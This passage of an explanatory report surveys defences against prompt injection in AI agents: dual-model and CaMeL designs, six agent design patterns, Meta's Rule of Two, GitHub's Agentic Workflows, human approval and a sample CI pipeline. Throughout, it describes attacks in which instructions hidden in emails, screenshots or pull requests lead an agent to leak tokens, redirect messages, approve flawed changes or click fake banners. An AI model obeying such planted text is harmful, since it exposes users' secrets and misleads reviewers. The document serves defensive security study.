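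All nine attacks still worked when the agent could only give advice, because they were meant to steal credentials, mislead reviewers or waste money, and none of them needed permission to merge. Removing that permission is still useful because it prevents an agent from putting a flaw into the product by itself.

Isbarov and colleagues recommend combining the first three measures for projects that automatically review outsiders' changes. This would still allow two attacks: using the description to prompt a false verdict, and wasting money. Limiting the description's length would reduce the spending, but it would also block some large legitimate changes.

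Adding the author filter to this combination blocks both remaining attacks, but the agent completes one fewer ordinary task. The filter alone did better in this test, with no successful attacks and four of the five ordinary tasks completed. The other measures would matter when the filter fails, for instance after a maintainer has merged a planted file, but the test didn't include such a case. With only five ordinary tasks, the test also gives only a rough idea of how much each measure interferes with normal work.

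### Separating reading from acting

The GitInject countermeasures restrict an agent that both reads strangers' text and acts on it. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) instead proposes dividing these jobs between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and plans the actions but never sees untrusted content. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content but has no tools. An ordinary software controller passes values between them.

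Suppose a user asks an assistant to remind Priya about tomorrow's rehearsal and says that her address is in the latest email. The system would work like this:

1. The privileged model writes a plan: fetch the latest email, have the quarantined model find Priya's address in it, and send the reminder to that address.
2. The controller fetches the email and passes it to the quarantined model.
3. The quarantined model returns an address. The controller stores it under a label, such as ADDRESS, and tells the privileged model only that the label now has a value.
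4. The controller sends the reminder to whatever ADDRESS contains.

An instruction planted in the email can't make the assistant delete files, because the quarantined model that reads the email has no tools and the model that plans the actions never sees the email. But the instruction can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the controller would send the reminder there. Sending the attacker a rehearsal reminder does little harm, but sending a confidential contract could do a lot.

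Researchers at Google DeepMind identified this flaw in 2025 and designed a system called CaMeL to address it. CaMeL keeps the two models, but the privileged one writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of the Python language. The software that runs the program records where each value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that a value derived from an untrusted source also counts as untrusted. For the rehearsal reminder, the record would look like this:

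| Value | Source | Trusted? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text of the reminder | The user's request | Yes |
| Latest email | An outside sender | No |
| Priya's address | The quarantined model's reading of that email | No, because the email is untrusted |

Before sending an email, CaMeL checks a rule about who may receive it. For example, the rule might allow an address taken from an untrusted email only if it is already in the user's contacts. If the planted instruction substituted the attacker's address, the check fails and the user has to approve or cancel the message. The check doesn't depend on whether the untrusted email looks malicious, so rewording that email doesn't help the attacker.

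Someone has to write these rules and keep them up to date. If Priya has just changed her address, the user gets the same question that an attack would trigger, and people who see many such questions may stop reading them. The DeepMind researchers say that CaMeL doesn't fully solve prompt injection. Willison called his own earlier design "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and one mistake could let untrusted text reach the privileged model.

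According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL was much more secure than spotlighting, prompt sandwiching and tool filtering on the AgentDojo simulator, with a "comparatively modest" loss in completed tasks. The paper extends CaMeL to systems in which several agents work together. In one example, an instruction planted in a database reaches the agent that queries the database and then the agent that coordinates the work. Both agents have to treat the instruction as untrusted, even though the coordinator received it from another part of the same system.

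### Six designs for narrower agents

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action that could do harm. The paper describes six designs that follow this principle to different degrees.

| Design | How it limits the agent | What an attacker can still change |
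| --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads their results | The choice of action, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside content | What the agent puts into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer for the attacker's own document |
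| Dual model | The model that plans never sees outside content | The values that the quarantined model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a whole program before it reads outside content, as in CaMeL | Values in the program, unless a rule blocks them |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | The search or action chosen before the removal |

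The same designs can limit the effect of instructions planted in an image. A quarantined model could look at a screenshot attached to a bug report and answer only yes or no to whether it shows an error message. A planted instruction could make that answer wrong, but the instruction itself couldn't reach the next model through a yes or no.

In the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider for coding agents, a quarantined model converts outside code and documentation into a formal list of functions, with each name limited to, say, 30 characters. An instruction is unlikely to survive that conversion, but the coding agent loses the explanations and examples that make documentation useful.

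Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe such drawbacks but don't measure how many tasks agents complete. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable security with current language models, and they recommend building agents for specific jobs. This advice suits a pipeline better than a personal assistant, because a pipeline's steps are mostly known in advance.

### A fixed plan for an agent that reads screens

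Planning everything in advance is harder for a computer-use agent, which normally decides each click after looking at a new screenshot. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to this kind of agent. The planning model never sees the screen. It writes a program with branches for the situations it expects, such as one that closes a cookie banner and another that continues if there is no banner. While the program runs, a quarantined model describes the screen and finds buttons, and a separate yes-or-no check selects the branch.

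These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans in AgentDojo. Around half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that a given run didn't use.

Foerster and colleagues tested the system on OSWorld, a collection of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. The table covers the tasks each agent solved without the protection.

| Agent | Tasks solved without protection | Solved with protection, one attempt | Solved with protection, up to five attempts |
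| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UI-TARS | 60 | 25 (42%) | 39 (65%) |
| OpenCUA | 76 | 22 (29%) | 48 (63%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 31 (28%) | 62 (57%) |

According to the abstract, Claude retained up to 57 per cent of its performance. That figure counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded, so a real system would need some way to recognise the successful attempt. On a single attempt, the protected agent kept little more than a quarter of the tasks.

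Foerster and colleagues also report that protection improved the performance of a small model, UI-TARS, by up to 19 per cent. The share of all tasks solved rose from 24.4 to 29.0 per cent, but the higher figure allows three attempts. On one attempt, the protected agent solved 15.0 per cent of the automatically graded tasks, while the unprotected agent solved about 17.7 per cent, apparently also on one attempt. Protection therefore reduced performance when the number of attempts was the same. The protected agent also used about 1.9 times as many tokens.

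In return, text on the screen can't add an action to the plan. But an attacker can still influence which planned action the agent takes and where it takes it. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. If the plan includes closing any cookie banner, an advert can imitate one so that the agent clicks through to the attacker's website. A perturbation in an advert can have the same effect by making the quarantined model return the wrong position for a button.

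The researchers tried checking the model's answers against the web page's code and against a second model. The fake banner got past the code check on one type of advert, and the second model couldn't reliably tell fake banners from real ones without raising many false alarms. The perturbation fooled both kinds of check. CaMeL's rules about trusted values would also be hard to apply here. A rule can restrict who receives an email, but a click could close a banner or delete a server, depending on what is under the pointer.

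### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a simpler test to apply before they build anything. It lists three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent should have no more than two of these in one session. If a task needs all three, the agent needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check.

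The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but property C also includes an agent's ability to make changes, so the rule addresses sabotage as well as data theft. An agent that reads strangers' pull requests and can merge them into a live product has all three properties, even if it can't send data out.

One of Meta's examples is an agent that writes and runs code on a company's production systems. It needs B and C, so Meta restricts A by filtering the agent's sources according to who wrote them. An agent's permissions can also change during a session, but only in one direction. For example, an agent could search the internet without access to internal systems, then lose its outside connection before it gains that access. It may have picked up a planted instruction while searching, so the connection must stay closed and the agent must not be able to do damage to internal systems.

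Starting a new session clears what the agent has read, but only if nothing untrusted carries over. If one agent summarises a stranger's pull request and another uses the summary to decide on a release, the second agent also has property A, because the summary may contain the stranger's instruction in the first agent's words.

Meta says following the rule isn't enough by itself. A person may approve a warning without reading it, and an agent with only two of the properties can still give false information. A review agent with no access to secrets and no permission to merge would satisfy the rule, but a planted instruction could still make it praise a dangerous change.

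### How GitHub checks an agent's proposed changes

GitHub has built a similar separation into Agentic Workflows, its system for running agents in pipelines. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) says the system's designers assume that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, and will misuse the channels it is allowed to use.

The agent runs in a container, an isolated part of the runner, and the secrets stay in other containers. It sends requests to the language model through a proxy, which adds the API key. A firewall limits which internet addresses the agent can reach. A misled agent can still use the model and run up costs, but it can't copy the key into a comment, because the key is never in its container.

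The agent can read from GitHub but can't write to it directly. To post a comment or open a pull request, it submits a structured request, which the system holds until the agent has finished. Ordinary software then checks whether the workflow allows this kind of action, whether the agent has exceeded a limit (such as three pull requests per run), and whether the content includes secrets or unwanted links. A separate job with the necessary permission carries out the requests that pass. According to GitHub's documentation, even a fully compromised agent can't directly modify the repository.

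These checks can stop an agent from filing 50 issues or editing code when its job is to comment, but they don't verify that a comment is true. A review that wrongly calls a change safe would pass, because it is one permitted comment with no secret or suspicious link. The protection from separating the jobs also depends on which actions the project permits. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* notes that some configurations merge pull requests automatically. In a project that allows this, a misled agent can request a merge, and the separate job may carry it out.

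The container may also leak a secret from a folder that nobody thought to hide. GitHub hides selected folders but lets the agent read the rest of the runner's files, because coding agents need compilers and other programs. GitHub describes its design in detail but reports no tests of how well it resists attacks.

### Human approval

A person can stop an action even after every other safeguard has failed. Maintainers can approve an agent's run before it starts, or approve a particular action before the agent carries it out.

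GitHub can require a maintainer to approve each run that an outsider's pull request would trigger. If the maintainer refuses, the agent never reads the planted text, so it can't leak a token or waste money. But Isbarov and colleagues point out that an approved run has no extra protection. The maintainer also has to inspect the contribution before the agent can help inspect it, which removes much of the benefit of automation.

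An agent that needs a person's approval only for risky actions can do its reading without interruption. Willison expects this safeguard to fail if the requests are frequent, because people will learn to click "OK" as fast as they can. He later cited Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Both points are reasons to doubt the safeguard, but neither measures how often people approve harmful requests.

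How carefully people review approval requests depends heavily on how many they receive. If a pipeline requires approval 40 times a day and each check takes three minutes, a reviewer spends two hours a day on them and will probably start to skim. One request a day to publish a release is much easier to take seriously.

The approver also has to be able to recognise the harm. A request to send a calendar to an unknown address looks wrong whatever prompted it. A reviewer who reads the changed lines can see that an agent has added an administrator account to a website, even without knowing about the image that caused it. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a misled coding agent has many less obvious options. For example, it can add a reference to a malicious package instead of asking to install it, and leave the user to install the package when the program won't build.

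Sometimes the approver can judge an action only by looking at the evidence behind it. If an agent proposes restarting a service because of something in a screenshot, the approver needs to see that screenshot as the model received it. Even then, they could miss faint text and wouldn't recognise a perturbation, so they would also need evidence from another source, such as the service's error count.

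Approval therefore works best for a few serious actions whose effects a person can check independently. It can't make up for giving the agent permissions it never needed.

### An example pipeline

Suppose a bus company keeps the code for its timetable website in a public repository. A stranger submits a pull request that corrects the name of a bus stop and includes a screenshot of the corrected page. The screenshot also contains an instruction to AI agents in letters too faint for the maintainers to notice.

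In the riskiest setup, one agent reviews the change, builds the site and deploys it in a single session. The agent can write to the repository and has a publishing token and a login for the company's servers. Once it opens the screenshot, it has all three of Meta's properties. If the agent follows the instruction, it could approve the change, add a hidden account to the site and release the site, or copy the token into a public comment.

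The company could use agents for the same work with far fewer permissions by giving each stage its own session and runner:

| Stage | What it can do | What it can't reach | What the screenshot could still achieve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review | Read the code and the proposed change, and submit one comment for checking | Secrets, merging, most of the internet | A false review or wasted spending |
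| Build and test | Run the proposed code, and let an agent suggest a repair as a new pull request | Secrets, and any cache that releases use | A harmful line in the suggested repair, if the agent sees the screenshot |
| Release | Build the merged code with a fixed script and publish it with a short-lived credential | Other products' credentials, and any agent | Nothing directly |
| Deploy | Keep the new version or return to the last one | Customer data, permissions, repository files | Nothing, unless the image or text based on it reaches the agent |

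The review agent needs permission to read code and pull requests, which matches the read-only default in GitHub's Agentic Workflows. It loads its guidance from the company's main branch, so the stranger can't supply an instruction file. A separate job posts its comment. Since the repository is public, a misled agent has no private code to reveal.

The build stage runs whatever code the stranger submitted, so it would need to be free of secrets even without an agent. Ordinary scripts build and test the code. An agent starts only if a test fails, and it can suggest a repair but can't merge it. The stage also has its own cache, because a shared one gave Khan a route from Cline's issue-sorting agent to Cline's publishing credentials.

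A maintainer reads the changed lines before merging the change and approving the release. The release script needs permission only to publish the website. It doesn't use a language model, so it can't follow instructions in the screenshot.

After the release, an agent compares the site's error rate with the previous day's and chooses whether to keep the new version or restore an earlier one. It is an action selector with only these two options, and ordinary software carries out its choice. It receives only numbers, because logs and dashboard screenshots could contain text or images from strangers. A wrong choice might bring back an old bug, so the company should remove versions with known security holes from the list the software can restore.

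The company also has to limit what each stage passes to the next. If the deployment agent read the review agent's comment, it could receive an instruction that came from the screenshot. The company can avoid this by telling the deployment agent only whether the tests passed, as recorded by the testing software.

Merging the pull request creates another risk because it adds the screenshot to the project. As in Ghostcommit, a developer's agent could open the screenshot months later on a computer that holds real passwords. The limits on the pipeline don't protect that computer, so the developer's agent needs its own restrictions, such as being blocked from files that contain secrets. The company could also keep screenshots out of the repository unless the website uses them.

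The most serious remaining risk from the screenshot is that a maintainer trusts a false review. Suppose the stranger's change contains a security flaw, and the instruction makes the agent call the change safe. The agent can't merge the change, but a busy maintainer might. The company can reduce this risk by not counting the agent's review as one of the approvals a change needs, and by having a second person read any change to logins, build scripts or agent instruction files. Both rules take up staff time and might delay even a small fix, such as a corrected bus-stop name, until Monday.
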